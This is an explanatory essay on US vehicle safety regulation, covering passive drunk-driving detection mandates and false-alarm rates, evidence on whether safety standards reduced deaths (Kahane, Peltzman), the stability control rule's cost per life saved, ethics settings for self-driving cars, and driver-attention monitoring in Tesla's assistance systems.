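Congress went much further against drunk driving. In the infrastructure law of November 15, 2021, it gave NHTSA three years to write a standard for devices that detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit use of the car.

The devices must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. They may measure the alcohol in the driver's body, detect impairment from the way the person drives, or do both. Engineers are working on sensors that sample the air near the driver or measure alcohol through the skin of a finger, and on cameras that track the eyes and face.

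Preventing drunk driving could save thousands of lives a year. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. The agency treats alcohol as a cause of 94 percent of such crashes and values each death at about $14.1 million, for a yearly cost of $165 billion. Deaths fell to 11,904 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

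More than half of the people killed in drunk-driving crashes are the drunk drivers themselves, so such a device would protect them as well as strangers. But drunk people can't judge their own risk well, and few people think about driving drunk when they choose a new car. Someone who never drinks and drives would benefit almost entirely from the devices in other people's cars rather than the one in her own.

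Roll Call's *Infrastructure law has a mandate for tech to stop drunk drivers* (2021) reported that carmakers said they would comply, and quoted an analyst, Marc Scribner, who predicted that the department would miss the deadline and send Congress a report explaining why. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 but, as Scribner predicted, missed the November deadline and sent its explanation in December. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027.

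The agency's main reason is that the technology is not ready. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) reports that the agency had reviewed 331 systems for detecting impairment and found none on the market that could identify a drunk driver at the wheel. NHTSA also needs a test that gives the same result every time, and is building a machine that imitates a drunk person's breath. Deciding what the car should do when it detects impairment on the road is harder, because another vehicle may hit it if it stops in its lane.

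Limited capacity has probably slowed the work too. Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### How many sober drivers a small error would stop

Even a very accurate device would wrongly stop many sober drivers, because Americans drive so often and are nearly always sober. NHTSA cites a survey-based estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 622 million a day. If the device wrongly stopped 0.1 percent of those trips, it would stop about 622,000 a day, or 227 million a year.

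The agency's estimate is much lower. It says 99.9 percent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. It does not explain how it got this range, and its own trip count gives a figure at least several times higher. The range would fit an error rate of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 99.9 percent accuracy implies.

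The share of stops that are mistakes also matters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. In the table, each of these episodes counts as one trip, and the device's assumed error rate is the same for sober and drunk drivers.

| Error rate | Sober trips stopped per year | Sober trips stopped per day | Share of all stops that are mistakes |
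|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 billion | 6.2 million | 95% |
| 0.1% | 227 million | 622,000 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 23 million | 62,000 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 2.3 million | 6,200 | 2% |

At 99.9 percent accuracy, nearly two of every three people the device stopped would be sober. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would average one wrongful stop a year. But the errors would cluster, and a driver whose medical condition or night-shift tiredness triggered the sensor might be wrongly stopped every week. NHTSA knows of no technology whose developers claim accuracy close to 99.9 percent.

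A second test could reduce wrongful stops. If two sensors each made an error on one sober trip in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only one trip in a million, or about 227,000 trips a year. Two breath sensors would not achieve this, because a drunk passenger could trigger both. A breath sensor and a camera, a combination the law allows, might come closer.

Another solution is to put the device only in the cars of people who are likely to drive drunk. States already order many convicted drunk drivers to install an ignition interlock, which requires a breath sample before the engine will start. Interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk since 2006, including 336,000 in 2025, according to Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) figures reported in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026). One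 person may make several attempts, so the number of drunken trips prevented is smaller. A larger share of alarms should be correct among convicted drivers, but this approach cannot stop anyone before a first conviction.

### The "kill switch" campaign

The law defines the planned technology as a device that detects impairment and limits the car, with no role for an official or a remote signal. Opponents call it a kill switch, and the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that it would empower the government to disable cars remotely. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both rebut the kill switch rumour.

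Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky has made a better argument. He warned that the systems could mistake safe drivers for impaired ones and disable their cars in dangerous conditions, according to CBT News. Tennant (2026), in The New American, quotes him asking, "how will you appeal your roadside conviction?" A driver can contest a police officer's accusation in court, but that process would be too slow to help someone whose car will not start at midnight.

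On January 22, 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 to reject Massie's amendment to cut off funding for the rule, according to the Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In May, a House Transportation Committee document set out an amendment by Representative Eric Burlison to repeal the requirement. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a transport funding bill that bans spending money to develop the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

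That was only a committee vote, but opponents did not need to win quickly. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the technology, pointed out that by late October, nearly five years after the law passed, NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule.

### A large public benefit with few willing buyers

On purely economic grounds, a device with a 0.1 percent error rate might still be worth having. If it prevented every alcohol-related death, the yearly benefit of $165 billion would come to about $730 for each of its 227 million wrongful stops, or about $180 if it prevented only a quarter of them. A ten-minute delay costs far less than that, although a stop that left someone stranded in a blizzard could cost much more. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says that adding the function to a driver-monitoring camera already in the car could cost less than $10 per vehicle. MADD campaigns for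 the rule, and its figure assumes software that NHTSA has not yet found to be accurate enough.

Few people would choose such a device, even if the total benefit were that large. A sober driver who bought one would face its wrongful stops, but almost all her protection would come from devices in other people's cars, whether or not she had one herself. People who drive drunk have the strongest reason to avoid it. Drivers will remember missing a flight because of a faulty sensor, but hardly anyone will know that she is alive because a drunk stranger's car didn't start.

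Weak demand from buyers is therefore poor evidence against a requirement of this kind. It also doesn't mean that voters would oppose one. In a 2024 IIHS survey, more than 60 percent of American drivers said they would accept a warning when they exceeded the speed limit, and about half said they would accept a car that made speeding harder. Their answers didn't commit them to anything, but people may agree to a restriction that binds everyone even if they wouldn't pay to be the only ones bound by it.

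Objections about error are strongest when a device overrules the driver. If a speed-assistance system misreads a sign, the driver can ignore the beep, but a false reading from an alcohol detector can leave a sober person unable to get to a hospital. Letting drivers override the detector would let drunk drivers do so too. The 1974 interlock showed how quickly the public turns against cars that fail to start for no good reason. NHTSA therefore has reason to demand far better accuracy from the detector than a warning would need, and to decide what happens after a false alarm before it requires anyone to buy the device.

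Privacy objections depend on what happens to the readings. A sensor that checks the driver's breath and then deletes the result reveals very little, but one that stores results or sends them to the carmaker creates a record that insurers, police or divorce lawyers might want. ArcaMax reports that Representative Frank Pallone told the House the technology under development does not track a car's location or keep data that would compromise privacy. MADD says the law does not authorise anyone to collect or sell drivers' data. But it may not forbid collection either, and carmakers already gather data from their cars for other purposes. NHTSA could address most of these objections by requiring the device to keep its readings inside the car and erase them after each trip.

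## Did car safety rules reduce deaths?

Seat belts, airbags and collapsible steering columns have been in American cars long enough for researchers to look for their effect on deaths, whereas NHTSA can only forecast what an alcohol detector would achieve. In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks, including pickups, vans and SUVs. In 2012, 21,696 died, although Americans drove four times as many miles, so deaths per mile had fallen by 81 percent.

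Safety rules caused part of that fall only if the devices save lives on real roads and the rules led carmakers to fit more of them, or to fit them sooner.

### How NHTSA counts lives saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that safety devices in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives from 1960 through 2012. In 2012 alone they saved 27,621, more than half of them through seat belts. Fewer than one in 200 of all the people saved were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

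Kahane used recorded deaths to estimate how many lives safety devices had saved, since those lives cannot be counted directly. For each death in the federal database, he identified the safety devices in the vehicle and estimated how many more people would have died in similar crashes without them. He based these estimates on NHTSA's earlier studies of how well each device works.

Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal crashes with other vehicles in 1999 cars. Airbags cut the risk of death by 25.3 percent, so without airbags there would have been 381 ÷ 0.747, or 510 deaths. Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so without airbags or belts there would have been 879. Steering columns that absorb the force of the driver's chest cut it by 12.1 percent, so without any of the three devices there would have been 1,000. Together, the devices therefore saved 619 lives in this example. Removing them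 in a different order would change the number of lives credited to each, but not the total.

This method assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. It also compares real cars with hypothetical ones that still had 1960 technology and whose occupants never wore belts. Mashaw and Harfst object that car design is unlikely to have stayed the same for forty years without regulation. Kahane's total includes devices that carmakers fitted before any rule required them, and some that no rule ever required. It therefore estimates how many lives the devices saved, which is only an upper limit on how many the rules saved.

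Kahane also compared the safety devices with everything else that affects road deaths, such as better roads, faster medical care, less drunk driving and a smaller share of young drivers. Between 1960 and 2012, the devices cut the risk of death per mile by 56 percent, and everything else cut it by 57 percent. Together they reduced the risk to 19 percent of its 1960 level (0.44 × 0.43).

Most of the gain from causes other than safety devices came between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their teens and the country finished many of its interstate highways. Most of the gain from devices came after 1983. The only abrupt improvement was between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws led millions of people to fasten seat belts their cars already had.

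### Peltzman's challenge

In 1975 the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that the first federal standards had not reduced deaths. He studied the safety features the government had required in the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists these as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels.

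In Peltzman's model, a driver wants to arrive both quickly and safely. Driving faster saves time but makes a crash more likely. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who therefore drives faster. This offsetting behaviour shifts some of the danger to people the belt does not protect.

More reckless driving could cancel the gain from a safety device. In a hypothetical example, 75 of every 100 people killed on the roads are in cars and 25 are on foot, and a new device cuts a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent. If people drive as before, deaths fall to 85. If they drive more recklessly and have 18 percent more crashes, deaths return to about 100, but about 71 of the dead are in cars and 29 are on foot.

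To test the idea, Peltzman needed to know what the death rate would have been without the standards. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls having a research assistant estimate that rate statistically and compare it with the actual one. They found no benefit from the standards. Peltzman related published totals of road deaths to income and other factors, and concluded that more deaths among people outside cars had offset the effect on those inside.

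Other researchers soon criticized Peltzman's statistics. The 1976 *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for yearly deaths and found them too unstable to predict what would have happened without the standards. It also found that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his results across places conflicted with his results over time.

Leon Robertson, the IIHS researcher who had observed belt use in interlock cars, also criticized Peltzman's study. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted Peltzman's result with studies in which belts and the new car designs had substantially reduced deaths in crashes. Those studies are better evidence on whether the devices protect people in a crash, but they do not refute Peltzman by themselves, because he thought the devices led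 to more crashes.

In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly altered its result. Their own analysis of death rates indicated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Kahane used a different method, and his yearly figures for that decade add up to about 28,800 lives saved.

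Peltzman might have missed a real benefit because it was still small. In 1972, many cars on the road had been built before the standards, and most people did not wear belts. Kahane estimates that safety devices prevented only about 5 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks that year. Other factors can change the yearly total by much more. Those deaths fell by 20 percent between 1973 and 1974, during an energy crisis that brought a national speed limit of 55 mph.

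Later studies disagreed about how much of the safety benefit was lost to riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the protection from safety devices greatly outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found some offsetting, and their own study of individual drivers suggested that riskier driving cancelled the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

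Two of those economists have since made a broader criticism. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that researchers cannot learn the full effect of a device by studying only crashes. The chance of dying is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. Police records may show that belts make a crash less likely to be fatal, but the records leave out everyone who did not crash, so they cannot show whether belted people crash more or less often.

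That is a serious objection to Kahane's total, which depends heavily on crash studies. His estimate could be wrong, but the objection doesn't establish by how much. Maheshri and Winston think statewide totals can give credible answers when laws change in some states and not in others. Cohen and Einav used such data to study belt-use laws. They found a smaller benefit than NHTSA had, which supports the complaint that crash studies overstate the benefits, but they found no significant sign of riskier driving.

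The evidence on seat belts therefore weighs against Peltzman's strongest claim, that riskier driving cancels the whole safety gain. The dispute over airbags and antilock brakes is less settled. How much drivers offset a safety gain probably also depends on the device. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working, so they may follow other cars more closely, but few know that their doors contain steel beams.

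### Requiring what carmakers already fitted

Even if the devices work, carmakers might have installed them without a rule requiring it. Mashaw and Harfst argue that this became more likely over time because NHTSA changed the kind of rules it wrote. At first, it tried to force carmakers to develop new technology. It lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. This was partly because judges wanted evidence from real roads that a device was practicable, and there was no such evidence for devices that nobody had installed yet.

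The courts were much more willing to uphold recalls than rules, so NHTSA turned to recalls, although a federal study published in 2008 attributed only 2.4 percent of crashes to vehicle failure. When the agency returned to writing major rules around 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting or planning to fit, so they had little reason to sue.

Mashaw and Harfst examined 18 safety technologies that NHTSA credited with saving lives in cars. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes part of their history, and told Congress in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial number of rules after its defeats. But Mashaw and Harfst found that most of the later rules had no measurable effect on deaths.

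Mashaw and Harfst also conclude that nearly three quarters of the fall in the death rate did not depend on the devices. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002. NHTSA estimated that without the devices the rate would still have fallen from 4.61 to 2.18.

That fraction depends on which cause is counted first, so it means less than it seems to. Other causes cut the rate by 53 percent, from 4.61 to 2.18, and the devices cut the remaining rate by 43 percent, to 1.25. If the devices' 43 percent cut is counted first, the rate falls from 4.61 to 2.64, and the devices account for 59 percent of the total reduction. Kahane's later comparison avoids this problem. In it, the devices and other causes each cut the risk by a little over half.

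The share of cars that had a device when a rule took effect can also mislead, because carmakers know years in advance that a rule is coming and some comply early. The deadline can raise the share too. According to Kahane, 3 percent of new cars had airbags in model year 1989, but 26 percent had them in 1990, when the requirement for automatic protection first covered every car.

Light trucks give a better estimate of no-rule adoption, the share of vehicles that would have had a device without a rule. NHTSA often applied a standard to cars years before extending it to light trucks. The same companies made both, so their trucks show how often they installed a known device when no rule required it. The table uses Kahane's figures for energy-absorbing steering columns and for the steel beams that strengthen doors against side impacts.

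| Model year | Steering columns, cars | Steering columns, light trucks | Door beams, cars | Door beams, light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1974 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| 1981 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| 1982 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1993 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| 1994 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Before the standard covered trucks, the steering columns reached about half of new light trucks within six years and nearly four fifths by 1981. Door beams spread much less. Four out of five new light trucks still lacked them nearly two decades after every new car had them, and then all new light trucks got them in a single year.

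Trucks are an imperfect stand-in for unregulated cars because they sit higher, so door beams may help their occupants less, and because carmakers could reuse steering parts they had already designed for cars. Still, the comparison shows that without a rule, the same companies can adopt one device widely and another almost never.

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that ratings and voluntary commitments can wholly replace mandatory standards, and they think that deferring to the industry's timetable for airbags may have led to more deaths. A rule that requires what nearly every car already has will meet little resistance but add little safety. Rules could add the most safety by requiring what carmakers have no plans to do, but those rules are also the hardest to defend in court.

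### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control is a good test of the argument because it saves many lives and was spreading quickly before NHTSA required it. A computer compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels, and can also reduce engine power, to help the car follow the driver's steering again. When the rear slides outwards on a bend, for example, braking the outer front wheel helps straighten the car.

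NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), estimated from crash data that electronic stability control prevents 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59 percent in SUVs. For single-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle rolls over, the estimates were 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for SUVs. Rollovers were killing more than 10,000 people a year.

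NHTSA expected that putting the device in every light vehicle would prevent 5,319 to 9,611 deaths a year, or 15 to 27 percent of the 36,110 annual deaths in crashes involving such vehicles. Kahane later estimated that it saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it. At that rate, a fully equipped fleet would have saved more than 6,000, which is within the forecast range. Kahane's estimate is only partly independent of the forecast, because it also relied on NHTSA's estimates of how well the device works.

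About 10 percent of new light vehicles had stability control in model year 2003 and 29 percent in 2006. In the summer of 2006, carmakers told NHTSA that they planned to fit it to 71 percent of their 2011 models. The rule, issued in April 2007, required 55 percent in model year 2009, 75 percent in 2010, 95 percent in 2011 and 100 percent in 2012. Companies that moved early earned credits they could use later. Among cars alone, Kahane found that the share rose from 20 percent in 2007 to 36 percent in 2009 and 75 percent in 2010.

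The rule's technical requirements also followed industry practice. Joan Claybrook, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, complained that the rule required less advanced systems than carmakers were already installing. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers*, Claybrook (2007) welcomed the faster schedule but feared that carmakers would stop selling the better systems.

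### How many lives the rule saved

The number of lives to credit to the rule depends on how many vehicles would have had stability control without it:

**Lives credited to the rule = the sum over model years of (actual share − no-rule share) × vehicles × baseline deaths per vehicle × effectiveness**

The baseline is the number of people who would die in crashes over the life of the vehicles if none had electronic stability control. Most of the figures come from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007). Americans bought about 17 million light vehicles a year, and 36,110 people a year died in crashes involving them. If those numbers stay steady, each model year eventually accounts for as many deaths as occur in one calendar year, or about 2.1 for every 1,000 vehicles sold. If electronic stability control prevents 15 to 27 percent of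 these deaths, fitting it to a whole model year saves 5,319 to 9,611 lives. Each additional 1 percent of a model year fitted with it therefore saves 53 to 96 lives.

In the table, the actual share is the minimum the rule required. The fast no-rule path assumes the share rises 8.4 percentage points a year, the pace implied by carmakers' 2006 plans, until it reaches 100 percent. The slow path assumes a rise of 6.3 points a year, the pace from 2003 to 2006.

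| Model year | Share under the rule | Fast no-rule path | Slow no-rule path | Gap, fast path | Gap, slow path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55% | 54% | 48% | 1 | 7 |
| 2010 | 75% | 63% | 54% | 12 | 21 |
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 61% | 24 | 34 |
| 2012 | 100% | 79% | 67% | 21 | 33 |
| 2013 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 12 | 27 |
| 2014 | 100% | 96% | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0 | 14 |
| 2016 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 0 | 8 |
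| 2017 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **74** | **165** |

On the fast path, the gaps add up to 74 percent of one model year, so the rule saves about 3,900 to 7,100 lives over the lifetimes of those vehicles. On the slow path, it saves about 8,800 to 15,900. The device itself saves 44,000 to 79,000 lives in vehicles from these nine model years. The rule therefore accounts for about 9 percent of the lives saved on the fast path and 20 percent on the slow path.

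A third possibility is that adoption would have stopped short of 100 percent because buyers of the cheapest cars would not pay for the device. NHTSA made a similar assumption when it estimated that the rule would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year, comparing full adoption with a share that stayed at 71 percent. On that assumption, the benefit continues indefinitely, and after ten model years it exceeds the slow path's total.

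The carmakers' plans may have been partly a response to government. Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2005 to write a rule on stability technology, and the agency acknowledged that the 71 percent figure might reflect this. If so, the fast path understates the effect of regulation. But road deaths fell sharply after 2005, and using the number of crashes in 2012 would lower all of these estimates by about a quarter.

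NHTSA also reasoned that adoption of a device as worthwhile as stability control should eventually approach 100 percent unless some market failure prevented it. It suggested that the failure was that part of the benefit went to people in other vehicles. Its own figures give that explanation limited support, since crashes between vehicles account for none of the lives saved by the rule in the low estimate and 437 of 2,534 in the high one. Buyers' lack of information seems a better explanation, because they cannot safely try out stability control on a test drive.

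### What each life saved cost

NHTSA put the cost of stability control at $111 per vehicle, plus $368 for antilock brakes if the vehicle lacked them. Most vehicles would have had some or all of the equipment anyway, so the rule added an average of $58 per vehicle. NHTSA estimated a cost of $180,000 to $450,000 for each life saved, counting injuries prevented as fractions of a life and subtracting savings such as less damage to cars.

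The number of cars that would have had the device without a rule affects this figure much less than it affects the number of lives saved by the rule. If a carmaker would have installed the device anyway, the rule doesn't save any lives in those cars, but it doesn't raise their price either. A rule that only slightly speeds up the spread of a good device therefore has a small benefit and a small cost.

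The standards as a whole also look inexpensive for what they achieved. Mashaw and Harfst report that the standards added $839 to the cost of a 2001 car. If that applied to all 17 million new vehicles a year, the total would be about $14.3 billion. Kahane estimated that safety devices saved 25,691 lives in 2002, so the cost would be roughly $560,000 per life. This figure is crude because many vehicles on the road in 2002 were older and some of the devices were voluntary.

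| Measure | Cost per life saved, in dollars of the time |
|---|---|
| Seat belts (Levitt and Porter) | $30,000 |
| Stability control rule (NHTSA) | $180,000 to $450,000 |
| All car safety standards (rough estimate) | $560,000 |
| Airbags (Levitt and Porter) | $1.8 million |

Even after adjusting for inflation, all of these costs are far below the current $14.2 million value of a statistical life. The rules would therefore be worthwhile even if drivers offset much of the benefit by taking more risks. For example, if riskier driving cancelled nine tenths of the benefit of stability control, each life saved would cost up to $4.5 million.

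Some safety rules cost more per life saved. *Regulating Automobiles* (Haight and Thieme, 2013), a paper critical of regulation, cites an estimate of more than $100 million per life saved for a rule meant to stop factory machines from injuring workers by starting unexpectedly. That money could save many more lives elsewhere.

### American roads and those of other rich countries

The United States has required safer cars for more than half a century, but its roads are unusually deadly for a rich country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 11.1 road deaths per 100,000 Americans in 2019, compared with an average of 4.8 in 28 other high-income countries. Maheshri and Winston calculate that the American road death rate fell by about 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010 and has not fallen since.

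The stall is hard to explain if safer cars caused most of the earlier progress, because vehicles with stability control were replacing older ones during those years. Either the devices have achieved less than NHTSA estimates, or other risks have grown. The rise in pedestrian deaths since 2009 supports the second explanation, because most of the required devices do little to protect pedestrians.

The gap in road deaths between the United States and other rich countries is poor evidence on whether the rules work. Those countries also require cars to protect the people inside them, and their drivers buy many of the same models. Americans drive more than people in most of those countries, which accounts for part of the difference, and they tend to drive larger vehicles. Speed limits, road design, drunk driving and belt use also differ, and rules about what carmakers must install do not change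 most of these.

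## Settings in self-driving and driver-assistance systems

Stability control acts briefly when a car starts to skid. Newer systems steer, brake and accelerate for miles at a time, so their makers have to program some decisions that drivers used to make. They must choose whom the car should protect if it can't protect everyone. They must also choose how closely the car checks that the driver is paying attention, which matters far more often.

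### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans what a self-driving car should do if it could avoid killing pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. The research, which *Science* published in 2016, consisted of six online surveys with 1,928 participants, who earned 25 cents each and were not necessarily representative of Americans.

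In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 percent would sacrifice the passenger to save one pedestrian.

People were much less willing to own such a car. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still considered the sacrifice moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing program a median of 50 points for other people's cars and 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

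Participants also disliked the idea of a law that would remove the choice. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues feared that the law could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. Self-driving cars might prevent most ordinary crashes, and people who refused to buy them would keep driving themselves. Suppose these cars would prevent 20,000 deaths a year once everyone used them, and the sacrifice rule would prevent another 40 a year. If the law delayed universal use by one year, the rule would take 500 years to save as many lives as the delay lost.

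The surveys are weak evidence that buyers would stay away. No participant had to pay for a car, and the researchers warned that opinion on such a new subject might change. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and most cars carry only a driver. The opposition to a law may not last either. Most Americans opposed seat belt laws in 1984, but most wear belts today.

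### The argument for a mandatory ethics setting

An ethics setting is the part of a car's software that determines whom the car protects when it cannot protect everyone. In 2017 the scholars Gogoll and Müller argued that the law should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected, and that this would be in the owners' interest. They reasoned that if owners could choose, each would pick self-protection and all would end up less safe.

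In a hypothetical example, every dilemma sets one passenger against five pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Over her lifetime, each owner has a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger and therefore a five-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives her total risk of dying in a dilemma.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
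|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 5 in a million |

An owner lowers her risk by one in a million if her car is set to protect her, whatever other owners do. But if every owner chooses this setting, each faces a risk of five in a million instead of one in a million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and buyers of heavy vehicles face a similar one. Gogoll and Müller doubted that carmakers could solve the settings problem with a joint standard, because carmakers compete worldwide and their customers would want a different setting.

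The result depends on people sharing the risks fairly evenly. Someone who rides as much as the average person but walks less than a fifth as much is safer when every car protects its passengers than under the law. The gain also disappears if each dilemma is between one passenger and one pedestrian.

A more practical difficulty is that real systems make mistakes about what is on the road, whereas the surveys assumed that outcomes were known with certainty. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA reports that by May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints of Teslas braking for no apparent reason. If swerving is sure to kill a car's only passenger, it makes sense only if the chance that five people are really in danger exceeds one in five. Real dilemmas are so rare that false alarms could easily outnumber them, as they could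 with an alcohol detector.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues on moral grounds that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. Engineers would still have to decide how the car brakes and swerves, so some people would bear more of the risk than others even if nobody intended it. Germany took the lead in regulating self-driving cars with a 2021 act, but it has not fully settled how they should handle moral dilemmas. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of these dilemmas.

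Because the dilemmas are rare, the setting matters little to either side. At $13 million per statistical life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $13 to the owner. That is too little to justify turning down a car that prevents ordinary crashes, or passing a law that frightens buyers. How much room a car leaves at a crosswalk, or how fast it turns left across traffic, affects many more people.

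### Monitoring the driver's attention

Partly automated cars keep to a lane and hold a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Most of these cars therefore monitor the driver's attention and give warnings when it lapses. Owners deal with this safety setting on almost every trip. The warnings protect other road users as well as the driver, who has to put up with them.

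Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also change lanes, make turns and obey traffic signals. Neither makes the car self-driving, and Tesla tells owners to stay fully attentive.

Autopilot at first monitored drivers only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no hands, the car showed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the warnings grew louder, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

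Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. Roughly half of the warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough, which helps explain why owners found them a nuisance.

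The drivers soon learned the timing of the alerts. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. The drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each alert, so the fall in escalated warnings did not show that they had become more attentive. They had learned to nudge the wheel, much as users of an AI agent can learn to approve its actions without reading them.

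Fourteen drivers are a small sample, and 12 of the 16 lockouts came from one person. But IIHS found a similar problem among 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo with a comparable system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. This is a form of offsetting behaviour, since drivers used the assistance to do other things. According to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, IIHS sees no evidence in its data that adaptive cruise control and lane centering, the two main parts of these systems, improve safety.

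### What Tesla owners asked for and what NHTSA did

On New Year's Eve 2022, a Twitter user proposed letting owners with more than 10,000 miles on FSD turn off the "steering nag". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan". NHTSA began looking into the exchange, according to The Intercept (2023).

Drivers in general may want safeguards. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) found that drivers in a survey of more than 1,000 preferred systems with appropriate safeguards. But they were answering a questionnaire, and people who use the system daily have more reason to resent the reminders.

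Tesla owners can also choose how assertively FSD drives. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. In October 2025 Tesla added a faster driving profile called Mad Max. As with speeding, the owner saves time while other people bear part of the risk.

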